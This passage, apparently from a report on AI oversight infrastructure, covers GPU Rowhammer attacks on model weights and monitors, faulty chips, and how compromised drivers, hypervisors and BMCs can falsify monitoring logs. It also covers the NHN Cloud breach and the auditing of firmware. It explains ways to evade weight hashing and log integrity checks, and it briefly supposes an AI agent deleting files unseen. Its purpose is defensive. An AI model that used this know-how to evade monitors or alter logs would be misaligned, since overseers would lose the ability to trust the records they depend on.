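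Customers would quickly complain about a chatbot damaged this badly, but a damaged monitor might attract less attention. If a bit flip left the insurer's monitor unable to recognise harmful text, it could produce a long run of clean reports, just as a working monitor does when nothing is wrong. An operator could reasonably run a small monitor on a workstation card.

### From flipped bits to control of the server

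Three more attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, became public in April 2026, all demonstrated on the RTX A6000. Each used Rowhammer to alter page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. A program that can rewrite its own page table can reach other programs' memory, so the attacker no longer depends on where a bit flip lands.

The attacks could also spread from the GPU to the rest of the server. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes Andrew Kwong, a GDDRHammer researcher, as saying that his team's attack gave access to all of the server's main memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only with the IOMMU off, but *GPUBreach* gained full control of the server with it on by corrupting data that NVIDIA's driver trusted.

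In one *GPUBreach* experiment, researchers altered the copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, in GPU memory. They changed a single branch, a point where a program chooses between two paths, in the library's machine code. Accuracy fell from as much as 80 percent to zero, although every weight was still correct. If the insurer had hashed the weights in GPU memory at that moment, the hash would have matched.

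The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward.

### Error correction and its limits

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA recommended that owners turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. The RTX A6000 appears to store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. This lets the GPU repair one flipped bit, or detect two flipped bits without being able to repair them. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the repair corrupts a fourth bit and the program continues with bad data.

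The early attacks flipped so few bits that two rarely fell within the same 16 bytes. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) describes a way to flip far more. Its comparison, made with ECC off, shows how quickly the attacks improved.

| Attack | Public since | Cards | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2025 | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | April 2026 | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | RTX A6000 | 45 |
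| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 |

With ECC on, the researchers attacked four banks of an RTX A6000 and caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, plus one that it silently mis-repaired. They used each kind of error to gain full control of the server. Detection didn't stop the attack because programs on the GPU kept running for about ten milliseconds after an error, long enough to use the corrupted data. The attack using detected errors required the IOMMU to be off, while the one using the silent error worked with it on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final step took less than two minutes.

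Even when an attack failed, each detected error made the card unusable until someone reset it. The researchers could cause about one such error an hour, and they estimated that a cloud server under continuous attack would be unavailable for about five and a half hours a day.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack gave control of the server on all four cards with ECC on. The GPUThor paper demonstrates this only on the RTX A6000. The researchers used the other three cards through a cloud provider that didn't let them switch ECC on. The RTX A5000 was the most vulnerable card with ECC off, so with ECC on it would probably have done no better than the A6000. NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August, four days before the paper appeared.

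### Data-centre GPUs

Nobody has demonstrated Rowhammer on the GPUs that run most large language models. These GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found no bit flips on the A100, an older data-centre GPU with HBM, or on the RTX 3080, a laptop chip with GDDR6. Their later, much stronger attack also produced none on the HBM cards they tried, on newer GDDR6 cards, or on cards with GDDR6X, a faster variant.

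This is encouraging but doesn't prove that HBM is safe. Other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 using laboratory equipment that controls the memory directly. The A100 also has error correction inside its memory chips, which could have hidden single bit flips. *GPUBreach* notes that NVIDIA's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which include current data-centre chips, as possibly affected. The number of flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in roughly a year, so a negative result from 2025 is weak evidence about what an attacker could do in 2027.

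Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards would limit some of the harm, because they can isolate a detected error to the program it affects instead of stopping everything on the card. They still rely on a similar level of error correction, so a triple bit flip could in principle go unnoticed.

### Faulty chips

Hardware can also corrupt a model without an attacker. A chip with a manufacturing defect may multiply two numbers incorrectly and report no error, which engineers call silent data corruption. ECC doesn't help when the fault is in the arithmetic circuits, because the data in memory is correct.

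In 2021 Google engineers reported finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. In 2023 Alibaba researchers found that 3.61 in every 10,000 of the more than one million processors they studied caused silent corruption. At that rate, an operator with 100 processors would have about a 3.5 percent chance of owning at least one faulty processor. Both figures are for CPUs, and the rate for GPUs may differ.

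In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs and attributed six of them to silent data corruption.

- 16,384 GPUs × 54 days ≈ 885,000 GPU-days
- 885,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 147,000 GPU-days, or about 400 years of work by one GPU, per incident

An insurer with eight GPUs would expect an incident like this about once in 50 years, while a company with 10,000 would expect one about every two weeks. The true rate is probably higher, since the count includes only corruption that interrupted training and that engineers identified. In its report on its first Gemini models, Google similarly estimated that silent corruption would affect training every week or two.

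Eclypsium shifted a model's opinion on one chosen subject, which a random fault is unlikely to do. The greater difficulty for oversight is that defects differ from chip to chip. The laboratory may have tested the right weights with the right compiler on a GPU without defects, while one of the insurer's GPUs gets certain calculations wrong, and no hash would reveal the difference.

### Hashing the weights again during operation

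One way to narrow the integrity gap is to keep checking the weights after loading them, but this is slow for large models. NVIDIA's catalogue lists a 131-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1. A program that hashes two gigabytes a second would take about 66 seconds to check it, not counting the time to copy the weights out of the GPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes computing the hashes on the GPU instead, using the circuits that normally multiply matrices, so that checks can keep up with models of more than 100 gigabytes.

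Repeated hashing would work well against random flips in the weights. A flipped bit normally stays flipped until something overwrites it, so the next check would find it. The insurer could also reload the weights from verified files every night, which would remove any such damage without detecting it.

An attacker can alter the weights and restore the originals before the next check. Suppose checks take place every T minutes and an attacker who doesn't know the schedule alters the weights for d minutes, where d is less than T. The probability that a check falls within that period is d/T, so an hourly check has a 1 in 60 chance of catching a one-minute alteration. If the attacker does this 100 times, the chance of catching at least one alteration is about 81 percent. An administrator who knows the schedule can avoid the checks altogether.

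An attacker with the kind of access that *GPUBreach* demonstrated could also alter the hashing program itself. A regulator could prevent the program from returning a stored hash by sending a fresh random number r each time and asking for H(r ‖ w), the hash of r joined to the weights w. But the altered program could compute the correct answer from a clean copy of the weights kept on disk. The regulator would need further evidence that the hashed copy is the one used to serve customers.

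The check would also have to cover the GPU's program code, as the cuBLAS experiment shows, and the system prompts and adapters on Eclypsium's list. Known-answer tests, in which the operator regularly sends the service fixed questions and compares its answers with the expected ones, cover all of these and the weights, as well as faulty arithmetic. They would catch a model whose accuracy had fallen to 0.1 percent but would probably miss a change confined to one topic.

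### Separating memory and correcting errors

Separating customers from one another is a more direct defence against Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar explain that their attack on another customer's model requires both customers' data to be in the same memory bank. NVIDIA's MIG partitions give each customer separate memory channels, and confidential computing gives one customer the entire GPU, so both should prevent that attack. Neither helps if the attacker's program is already running in the customer's own share of the GPU. *GPUBreach* took over a server that only one customer was using, so the insurer also has to consider which of its own programs can use the GPU.

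ECC is still worth having despite GPUThor. It repairs ordinary single-bit flips and makes attacks slower and easier to notice, since an administrator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found that ECC on the RTX A6000 slowed machine-learning tasks by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6.5 percent of the memory. Some cloud providers evidently consider this too much, since *GPUBreach* found two that offered RTX A6000 or A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

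The insurer's cheapest precautions are to use GPUs with HBM, avoid sharing them, and turn on both ECC and the IOMMU. These precautions apply equally to the machine that runs the monitor and the one that runs the main model. The regulator would need to know these settings as well as the hash of the weights.

### Which of these faults open code would expose

Some of the weaknesses behind these attacks are in software. The driver decides where page tables go in memory, and *GPUBreach* depended on it placing them next to ordinary data. The driver is also involved in the ten-millisecond delay after a detected error. An auditor who could read the relevant code might have found both weaknesses, and NVIDIA could reduce both risks with an update. But an auditor would have to know about Rowhammer to see a problem with the page tables' location. The kernel-mode driver's source code was already public,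 but it helped the *GPUBreach* researchers find the weakness only once they were looking for it. They used a modified copy of the driver to record where the page tables were.

For the Eclypsium attack, open firmware would let outsiders see what each protective setting does, but not whether the insurer had switched the settings on. Eclypsium says how well these controls work depends on how operators configure and use them.

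The leaking charge is a physical property of the memory, and no source code describes it, but makers could still publish more about the hardware. The researchers had to work out by experiment how the RTX A6000 arranges its memory, how its built-in defence against Rowhammer works, and how its error correction groups the bits. With that information, independent engineers could have judged the strength of the error correction before NVIDIA recommended it. The weakness is harder to fix than software because the most promising remedies, such as memory that counts how often a program accesses each row, require new chips.

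Even a complete set of chip designs can't reveal manufacturing defects, because a defective chip doesn't match its design. To find defects, an operator has to run test calculations on each chip and compare the results with known answers. The operator also has to repeat the tests, because a chip that passes when new can become faulty with age.

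## Drivers, firmware and management controllers beneath monitors and logs

An operator that tests its chips or hashes its weights every hour has to record the results, and a regulator usually sees only that record. The software that writes the record runs on top of drivers, firmware and a baseboard management controller (BMC). Someone who controls one of these layers may be able to change both the system and the record of what it did.

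### What each low layer can do

An ordinary program, such as the insurer's text monitor, can read only its own memory. The operating system's kernel can read the memory of every program. Cloud data centres usually have another layer underneath, the hypervisor, which divides one physical server into several virtual machines and can normally read the memory of all of them. Part of the host firmware runs in a mode that lets it pause even the hypervisor, do some work and then let the hypervisor continue.

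The kernel-mode GPU driver has the kernel's privileges, although its job is only to operate the GPU. This is a particular problem on servers that run containers, because all the containers on a machine share one kernel. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) points out that a flaw in a kernel-level driver can give someone inside a container access to things outside it.

The table below shows the most a compromised layer could do on a typical server without confidential computing. Well-configured hardware prevents some of these actions.

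| Layer | Can read | Can change | Can switch off | Where a lasting change is stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-mode driver | Main memory and GPU memory | The same memory, including the kernel's lists of files and running programs | Security software, GPU error reports | The server's disk |
| GPU firmware | GPU memory, and main memory if the IOMMU allows it | Weights, results and the GPU's readings about itself | GPU readings and error reports | The server's disk or the graphics card |
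| Host firmware | Nearly all main memory | The operating system as it loads | Protections such as the IOMMU and secure boot | A chip on the server's board |
| BMC | The server's screen and sensors, and on some servers main memory | Host firmware, start-up settings, the whole operating system | The whole server | The BMC's own chip |

A monitor depends on every layer that could change what it reads or stop it from raising an alarm. Security software installed on the GPU server depends on all four layers. Readings of the GPU's temperature, power and workload start in the GPU's firmware and pass through the driver, so either could make a busy chip look idle. The baseboard management controller (BMC) keeps its own hardware event log, which doesn't need the operating system, but anyone who controls the BMC can usually clear the log.

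The insurer keeps its text monitor on a separate gateway to avoid relying on the GPU server. But if the insurer rents its computers from a cloud provider, the gateway may be a virtual machine that shares a physical server with other customers' machines or even with the insurer's own model. If it shares one with the model, a single compromised hypervisor could reach both. The insurer can ask the provider to keep the two on different hardware, but it usually has to trust that the provider has done so.

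### The path of a log entry

Suppose the model wrongly tells a customer at 2:02 p.m. that their policy doesn't cover burst pipes, and someone at the insurer later wants the record of that answer removed. The log entry passes through six stages, and a lower layer can interfere at each one.

1. The gateway decrypts the answer and hands it to the logging software. A compromised kernel could withhold the text or substitute another. Nothing later in the process can reveal this, because the original never entered the log.
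2. The software adds a serial number and the time. It gets the time from the server's clock, which the kernel can change. A false time could move the answer out of the period that a regulator is investigating.
3. The software computes the hash that links this entry to the previous one, and signs the result. If the signing key is in main memory, a compromised kernel or hypervisor could copy it. Keeping the key in a separate device prevents copying, but the compromised kernel could still ask the device to sign false entries.
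4. The operating system holds the entry in memory for a moment and then writes it to a drive. The kernel could report a successful write and discard the data. The drive has its own firmware, which could do the same.
5. The gateway sends a copy to a log store on another machine. A compromised layer could block the copy. It could not alter a signed entry undetected unless it also had the key.
6. The log store keeps the entry for five years. During that time the entry depends on the store's administrators and on the store's own drivers, firmware and BMC.

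An attacker who takes over the gateway at 3 p.m. can falsify every entry from then on, but cannot change the 2:02 entry if a copy has already reached a machine the attacker does not control. If the gateway sends copies only once an hour, the attacker could also change up to an hour of earlier entries.

Cryptography can protect log entries that are still waiting. In 1998 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a log in which every entry has its own secret key. The software uses key Kᵢ to compute a check value for entry i, derives the next key as Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ), where H is a hash function, and erases Kᵢ. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse H, so a thief who steals the current key cannot work out earlier ones. A trusted machine that knows the first key can recompute all the others and check the whole log. The thief can still delete entries from the end of the log, but cannot forge replacements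 for entries made before the break-in.

### The NHN Cloud breach

In December 2026 NHN Cloud, a large South Korean cloud provider, disclosed that attackers had reached the hypervisors at its data centre in Gwangju, the National AI Data Center. The centre opened in October 2023 and runs AI workloads for about 200 institutions and commercial clients, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026).

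The first known attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. According to the Korean news report *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026), which drew on the company's notice, the attackers used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to enter a container. Investigators later found malicious software on some hypervisors. Some customers' virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor had also exchanged data with computers outside the data centre.

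NHN Cloud noticed the breach on 5 December, nearly a week after the first attempt, according to Spider's Web's *Wielki włam hakerów do państwowego centrum. Tak się kończy brak aktualizacji sterowników* (2026). The company publicly confirmed the breach the next day and reported it to the Korea Internet and Security Agency. NHN Cloud staff blocked the attackers' addresses, isolated the machines they had used, revoked access credentials and shut off the programming interface of a compromised management tool. Antipov's *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* (2026) reported that staff had restored the interface in all regions by 9 a.m. on 7 December.

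NHN Cloud said the breach had exposed the contents of services running on the affected virtual servers, but that it had not confirmed any leak of personal data. It has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea, and has not said how many of them the breach affected.

The company also has not named the flaw or the driver version or, as KBY Technologies notes, explained how the attackers got from the container to the hypervisors. The driver flaw alone may have been enough, or they may have found a password or a second flaw once they were inside. The compromised management tool is another possible route. Investigators were still trying to establish when the hypervisors were compromised, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

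None of these news reports mentions altered logs or AI models. But a customer renting an affected virtual server would struggle to prove that its logs and models were unaltered, because an attacker who controls a hypervisor can normally change what a virtual machine has in memory, including its logs and the weights of any model it is running. If the insurer had been a customer, it would have had no support for its weight integrity claim, or for any log that existed only on that server, during the days in question. That period would begin on 29 November, because nobody can yet give a later date on which the hypervisors were still clean.

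### Known flaws in GPU drivers and GPU monitoring

On 30 September, two months before the attack, NVIDIA released fixes for 114 flaws in its GPU software. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 of them were in the display driver, which also runs GPUs that have no display. NVIDIA rated 63 of these as high severity and 35 as medium. They affected the kernel-mode layer and the firmware, among other parts, on both Windows and Linux. Depending on the flaw, an attacker might run their own code, gain extra privileges, read or alter data, or stop the system from working. The remaining flaws were in NVIDIA's software for sharing GPUs between virtual machines, and at least one was rated critical, the highest severity.

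Nobody has linked the attack on NHN Cloud to any of these flaws. If one of them was responsible, NHN Cloud had 60 days to install the fix. Spider's Web repeats rumors that the company was running an old, unpatched driver, but says nobody has confirmed the details. NHN Cloud says it has since applied security patches, but doesn't name them.

A server with every available update on 29 September still contained whichever of the driver's 98 flaws applied to it, and its owner could not have known. The count does not by itself show that the driver is badly written, since a company that searches harder finds more flaws.

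NVIDIA's GPU monitoring software also had a flaw. Its DCGM Exporter program collects each GPU's temperature, power use, workload and errors, and publishes them for an operator's monitoring system. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reports that researchers at the security company Lava found that outsiders could crash the program without a password by making it run out of memory. NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 28 July that rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10, and the findings reached the press in October.

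Between March and May 2026, Lava's researchers found more than 2,000 servers that offered these readings to anyone on the internet. The servers reported over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million, and belonged to nearly 300 organisations. About a quarter of the servers also exposed the diagnostic pages that made the crash possible. The researchers first blamed careless operators, but then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official version.

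DCGM Exporter does not see prompts or answers, so a crash would not affect the insurer's text monitor. A crash would matter more to an overseer who used the readings to check whether a company was running a large unreported training job. It would leave a gap that anyone who checks the readings regularly will notice. Altered GPU firmware could do worse by reporting normal idle readings while the chip was working. An overseer should ask for an explanation of every gap and also compare the readings with data from a source other than the GPU.

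### Flaws in management controllers

Nearly every server in a data centre has a baseboard management controller (BMC). Administrators can use it to restart the machine, install updates or replace the operating system. An attacker who takes over the BMC can do the same, and security software running on the server's main processor can't inspect the BMC.

In August 2026 HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, presented two surveys of baseboard management controllers (BMCs) at the Black Hat conference. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) gives the main figures.

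| | Reachable from the internet | Inside company networks |
|---|---|---|
| BMCs found | More than 86,000 | 126,761 |
| Share with at least one critical flaw | 54 percent | Nearly 29 percent |
| Approximate number with a critical flaw | 46,000 | 37,000 |

As many as 75,000 of the BMCs on the internet still had a flaw that dates from 2013. It lets an attacker obtain data and use it to guess an administrator's password on their own computer, where the BMC can't limit the number of guesses. Moore also announced more than a dozen new flaws in products from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. Some let an attacker bypass the login and gain limited access, which other flaws could extend to full control. The affected products included the open-source OpenBMC and a version of it that NVIDIA uses.

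Attackers exploited a BMC flaw in 2025. The flaw was in MegaRAC, BMC software that American Megatrends (AMI) makes and many server manufacturers build into their products. In March, Eclypsium disclosed that an attacker could bypass MegaRAC's login. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and Eclypsium found more than 1,000 potentially vulnerable servers on the internet. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, the first BMC flaw on that list. CISA did not say who had exploited it or against whom.

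AMI had a fix ready when Eclypsium published, but AMI does not supply most server owners directly. Each manufacturer had to add the fix to its own firmware and release an update, and each owner then had to schedule time to install it. Such delays are common with BMCs and help explain why BMCs in use still have old flaws.

An attacker's software on a BMC, known as an implant, is stored on the BMC's own chip, so it survives if the owner reinstalls the operating system or replaces every disk. A firmware update would normally overwrite it, but an implant can interfere with updates. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant for HPE's BMCs that attackers had used to wipe servers' disks. It blocked firmware updates while falsely reporting that they had succeeded and displaying the new version number. However, an infected BMC still showed the old login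 page, which HPE had redesigned in the new version.

The false version number may be the most troubling detail for an overseer, because an inspector who checked the BMC's firmware version would have seen only the reassuring number that the implant reported. The only dependable way to remove the implant is to rewrite the chip from outside or replace the board, unless the BMC has separate hardware that checks the firmware before it starts.

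Operators can take simple precautions, such as putting baseboard management controllers on a separate network that only a few administrators can reach and recording all traffic on it. This blocks most outsiders but not the insurer's own administrators.

### Moving evidence off the machine

After the breach, NHN Cloud asked its customers to check their own firewall and network logs, going back to 29 November, for contact with two of the attackers' addresses. Logs kept on a separate system are useful because an attacker who controls a server can rewrite the files on it, but would have to break into the second system to change the logs there. Customers whose firewalls ran as virtual machines on an affected hypervisor would not have had this protection.

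An append-only log store accepts new entries but offers no way to edit or delete old ones until a set period has passed. The insurer could send each entry there within a second or so of writing it. To protect against its own administrators, the insurer could have an outside company run the store, or send the regulator the latest hash every few minutes. Some operators connect the store through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that an intruder cannot use the logging connection to attack the store.

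The network provides a second source of evidence. A passive optical tap splits the light in a fibre cable and sends part of it to a separate recorder. No software on the server can switch the tap off. If the insurer's traffic is encrypted, the regulator cannot read the conversations in the recording, but can still see which addresses communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. Suppose the log accounts for 2 gigabytes of answers in a day and the recorder shows 30 gigabytes leaving the building. The regulator would know that something was missing from the log, but not what.

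KBY Technologies relays a warning that finding traffic to the two addresses in the NHN Cloud case in network records would not prove that anyone had stolen data. It adds that finding no such traffic does not show that a customer was unaffected, because the attackers may have used other addresses too. A company that kept network records for only three days would have had none from 29 November by the time NHN Cloud noticed the breach.

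### Events that never reach the log

If compromised software on the gateway drops an answer before logging it, an append-only store can't protect that answer. Serial numbers don't reveal the omission, because the software can give the missing entry's number to the next entry. Regular "still running" messages show that the gateway is connected, but a compromised gateway can keep sending them.

A network tap misses anything that doesn't cross its cable. An administrator could use the BMC to start the server from a different disk, run the model without logging software, and carry the results out on a memory stick. An AI agent working on the server could delete files without sending anything over the network. Data could also leave through an untapped connection, such as the BMC's own network port or the fast links between GPU servers.

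Customers can help detect some omissions. Web browsers already rely on a similar system, Certificate Transparency, in which public logs record the digital certificates that identify websites. The insurer's gateway could give each customer a signed receipt containing the hash of their conversation. The log would arrange these hashes in a tree, where each node is the hash of the two nodes below it, and publish the single hash at the top. To prove that one conversation is among n entries, the insurer needs to supply only about log₂ n hashes, or 24 for a log of ten million. A customer who has a receipt but can't get this proof has evidence that the insurer left the conversation out.

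The method works best against large-scale omissions. If a fraction q of customers check their receipts and the insurer drops m conversations at random, the chance that someone discovers an omission is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. If one customer in a hundred checks, the chance of discovery is about 95 percent when the insurer drops 300 conversations and 1 percent when it drops one. A regulator could raise that chance by posing as a customer and checking its own receipts. Neither approach covers activity that involves no customer, such as an employee's private use of the model.

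### Unpatched flaws, undiscovered flaws and backdoors

Whether readable code would have prevented these incidents depends on the cause of each weakness. The 2013 flaw on 75,000 BMCs comes from the design of IPMI, a protocol for managing servers. The specification and the flaw are both public, so nobody needs more access to source code to learn about the flaw. Owners need to take their BMCs off the internet, and an overseer needs a reliable way to check that they have. The same applies to any server that still runs MegaRAC firmware from before the 2025 fix. In these cases, overseers need to see settings and installed versions, and iLOBleed shows why they shouldn't rely on the BMC alone for that information.

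Moore's new BMC flaws and the flaw in DCGM Exporter are different, because owners could not have patched them before researchers found them. People can find such flaws by reading code, but publishing the code doesn't ensure that anyone will find them. DCGM Exporter is open source, but Lava's researchers came across its flaw while investigating what servers exposed on the internet. OpenBMC, which is also open source, shared weaknesses with closed products. An overseer should assume that every layer, open or closed, still has undiscovered flaws, and favour arrangements in which no single flaw can defeat both the monitor and the log.

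It is not yet clear whether the attackers in the NHN Cloud breach used a flaw that NVIDIA fixed in September or one it didn't know about. If the flaw had been fixed, the lesson is mainly about how quickly operators install updates. If NVIDIA didn't know about it, prompt updates would not have stopped the attackers from entering the container. NHN Cloud or NVIDIA could settle the question by naming the flaw.

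No one has reported a deliberate backdoor in any of these cases, but one has been found in network equipment. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Part of the code let anyone who knew a secret password log in as an administrator. Juniper warned that a skilled attacker would probably delete the traces of such a login from the firewall's own log. A copy of the log on another machine could have preserved them.

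Moore, then at the security company Rapid7, published the password within days after studying the firewall's binary. Whoever wrote the password had made it look like a fragment of ordinary debugging code. The backdoor had been in Juniper's product since 2013, and random testing would have had almost no chance of finding the password. Reading the code is the most promising defence against this kind of weakness, provided the reader is suspicious enough to question a line that looks routine.

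A more careful saboteur would plant a flaw that looked like a mistake. Many of the 98 flaws in NVIDIA's driver were common programming errors, such as reading beyond the end of a block of memory. An outsider who finds one cannot tell whether the programmer was careless or dishonest. The maker's internal records of who changed each line, when and why would be better evidence than the code, but makers rarely publish those records, even when they publish the source code.

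## Auditing closed code and chips, and what audits find

Auditors have to look for both mistakes and sabotage, but the maker of the code or chip largely decides what they may examine. An overseer has five main ways to inspect the lower layers of the stack.

| Method | What the inspector needs | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public source review | Published source code | Flaws that somebody looks for and recognises | Code nobody reads, and changes made after publication |
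| Private source review | Source code, under an agreement with the maker | One reviewer's findings about one version | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Binary analysis | The firmware or driver file | Flaws and hidden functions in the shipped program | Files that tools cannot unpack |
| Formal proof | Source code, an exact specification and a great deal of labour | That the code meets the specification for every input | Mistakes in the specification, and faulty hardware |
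| Chip imaging | A sample chip, its design files and an electron microscope | That the sample matches the design | Flaws in the design, and every chip outside the sample |

### Old flaws in open firmware

The usual security argument for publishing code is that more people can then find its mistakes. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Host firmware is a good test of this, because most hardware makers build theirs from the open-source project EDK II.

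In October 2026 TianoCore, the group that maintains EDK II, disclosed a critical flaw in the code that lets a machine load its operating system over a network. Companies often start servers this way when they install many at once. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker who can reach a machine during this step, and who knows which firmware build it uses, can run code on it without a password before the operating system loads. In a laboratory, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot, the feature that should prevent this, was switched on.

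The mistake dates from April 2008. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers had since revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had tested it by feeding it malformed input to make it fail. In January 2024 researchers disclosed nine other flaws in the same package, but this did not lead anyone to the 2008 mistake. The package had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

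TianoCore has fixed the source code, but each hardware maker must build the fix into its own firmware for each model. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months.

Bugs can also survive in code that isn't neglected. The developers of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, are known for auditing their own code. The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate OpenBSD Root Exploit Chaining 37-Year-Old Shared-Memory Bug* (2026) describes an error older than OpenBSD. Combined with a second flaw, it let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The developers have fixed both.

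### The OpenBMC flaws

OpenBMC is open-source firmware for baseboard management controllers (BMCs). According to *Lights Out*, the slides for Moore's (2026) Black Hat talk, its users include Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA, H3C and the largest cloud companies.

todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, a post on runZero's blog dated 15 September, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's code for IPMI, the server management protocol. Some let an attacker bypass the login, and others let someone with limited access gain more. Moore found flaws in OpenBMC as part of his wider survey of BMCs, and he credits the security researcher Gadi Evron with collaborating on the OpenBMC audit.

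It is unclear how long the flaws had been in the code. In 2021 Google researchers reported another flaw in OpenBMC's IPMI code, which gave attackers administrator access. It received the maximum severity score of 10, and the developers made five changes to fix it. Either the newer flaws were already there and everyone who worked on that repair missed them, or developers introduced them later and no one reported them until 2026. Both possibilities count against public review, because a maximum-severity flaw is a strong reason to reread the surrounding code.

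Closed products did no better in Moore's survey. runZero notes that researchers had rarely re-examined the core IPMI code since 2013, when Dan Farmer showed that the protocol itself had severe weaknesses. Moore found that three codebases by different teams lacked the same security check. This seems more likely to stem from a shared cause, such as a confusing specification, than from whether each team published its code.

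Popular open code also has many variants. Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* describes how hard it is to track flaws across the versions that IBM, Intel and Supermicro maintain, so a fix in the main project doesn't mean that a particular server has it. Closed code that several companies share has the same problem. Microsoft had built its management software on AMI's, and said in a statement published by CERT/CC that it would take AMI's patch for one flaw in that software.

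### Where open code helped

The best-known success is the discovery of the xz backdoor. A Microsoft engineer noticed that logins had become slightly slow, traced the delay through the published files and exposed the backdoor about five weeks after its release. In Juniper's closed firewall software, the earliest unauthorised code dated from 2012 and remained for about three years. But openness also helped the xz attacker, who had joined the project as a volunteer.

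Openness has a clearer advantage once someone finds a flaw. In September 2026, an unreleased Anthropic model found the EDK II mistake from the source code alone. It then wrote a fix, tests for the fix, versions of it for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked the work before sending the fix to the maintainers. An outsider who finds a flaw in closed firmware can report it, but usually has to wait for the maker to write the fix.

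AI has made such searches much faster. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

Repairs have not kept up with disclosures. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them, about one in eight, according to its running count (Anthropic, 2026). Some maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic. For an overseer, an open component with a long list of known, unrepaired flaws may be worse than a closed one whose maker employs people to fix its flaws.

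### Private reviews of closed source

Makers who won't publish their code may still show it to a reviewer. In 2023, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-centre hardware, worked with Microsoft and Google to start a programme for such reviews, called Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.).

1. A device maker hires a security company from an approved list.
2. The company reads the firmware's source code and tests it within a defined scope.
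3. The maker fixes problems that the review turns up.
4. The reviewer signs a short public report that gives the firmware version, its hash, the scope, the completion date and any remaining issues with their severity.

Customers can compare the hash in the report with the hash of the firmware they received, but they depend on the reviewer to check that the maker built that binary from the reviewed code. The maker also pays the reviewer, although being on the approved list gives reviewers a reputation to protect.

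A thorough private review can find serious problems before they put customers at risk. In 2023 Google published its review of TDX, Intel's technology for isolating virtual machines from the cloud provider. Over nine months, Google's researchers considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten security issues. Google had good reason to be thorough because it planned to offer TDX to its own customers.

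Repeated expert review can also miss a flaw for years. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, disclosed a flaw in Infineon's security chips, which are used in YubiKey login devices and others. A thief with laboratory equipment could copy a secret key from a stolen device. Roche reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level certification evaluations. He found it by measuring electromagnetic signals from the hardware.

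An overseer can estimate how much a review has missed by hiring two teams that don't communicate. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Bell Labs engineers applied it to software reviews in the early 1990s. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

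Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 120. The teams have found 60 different flaws between them, so about 60 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

### Binary analysis with AI

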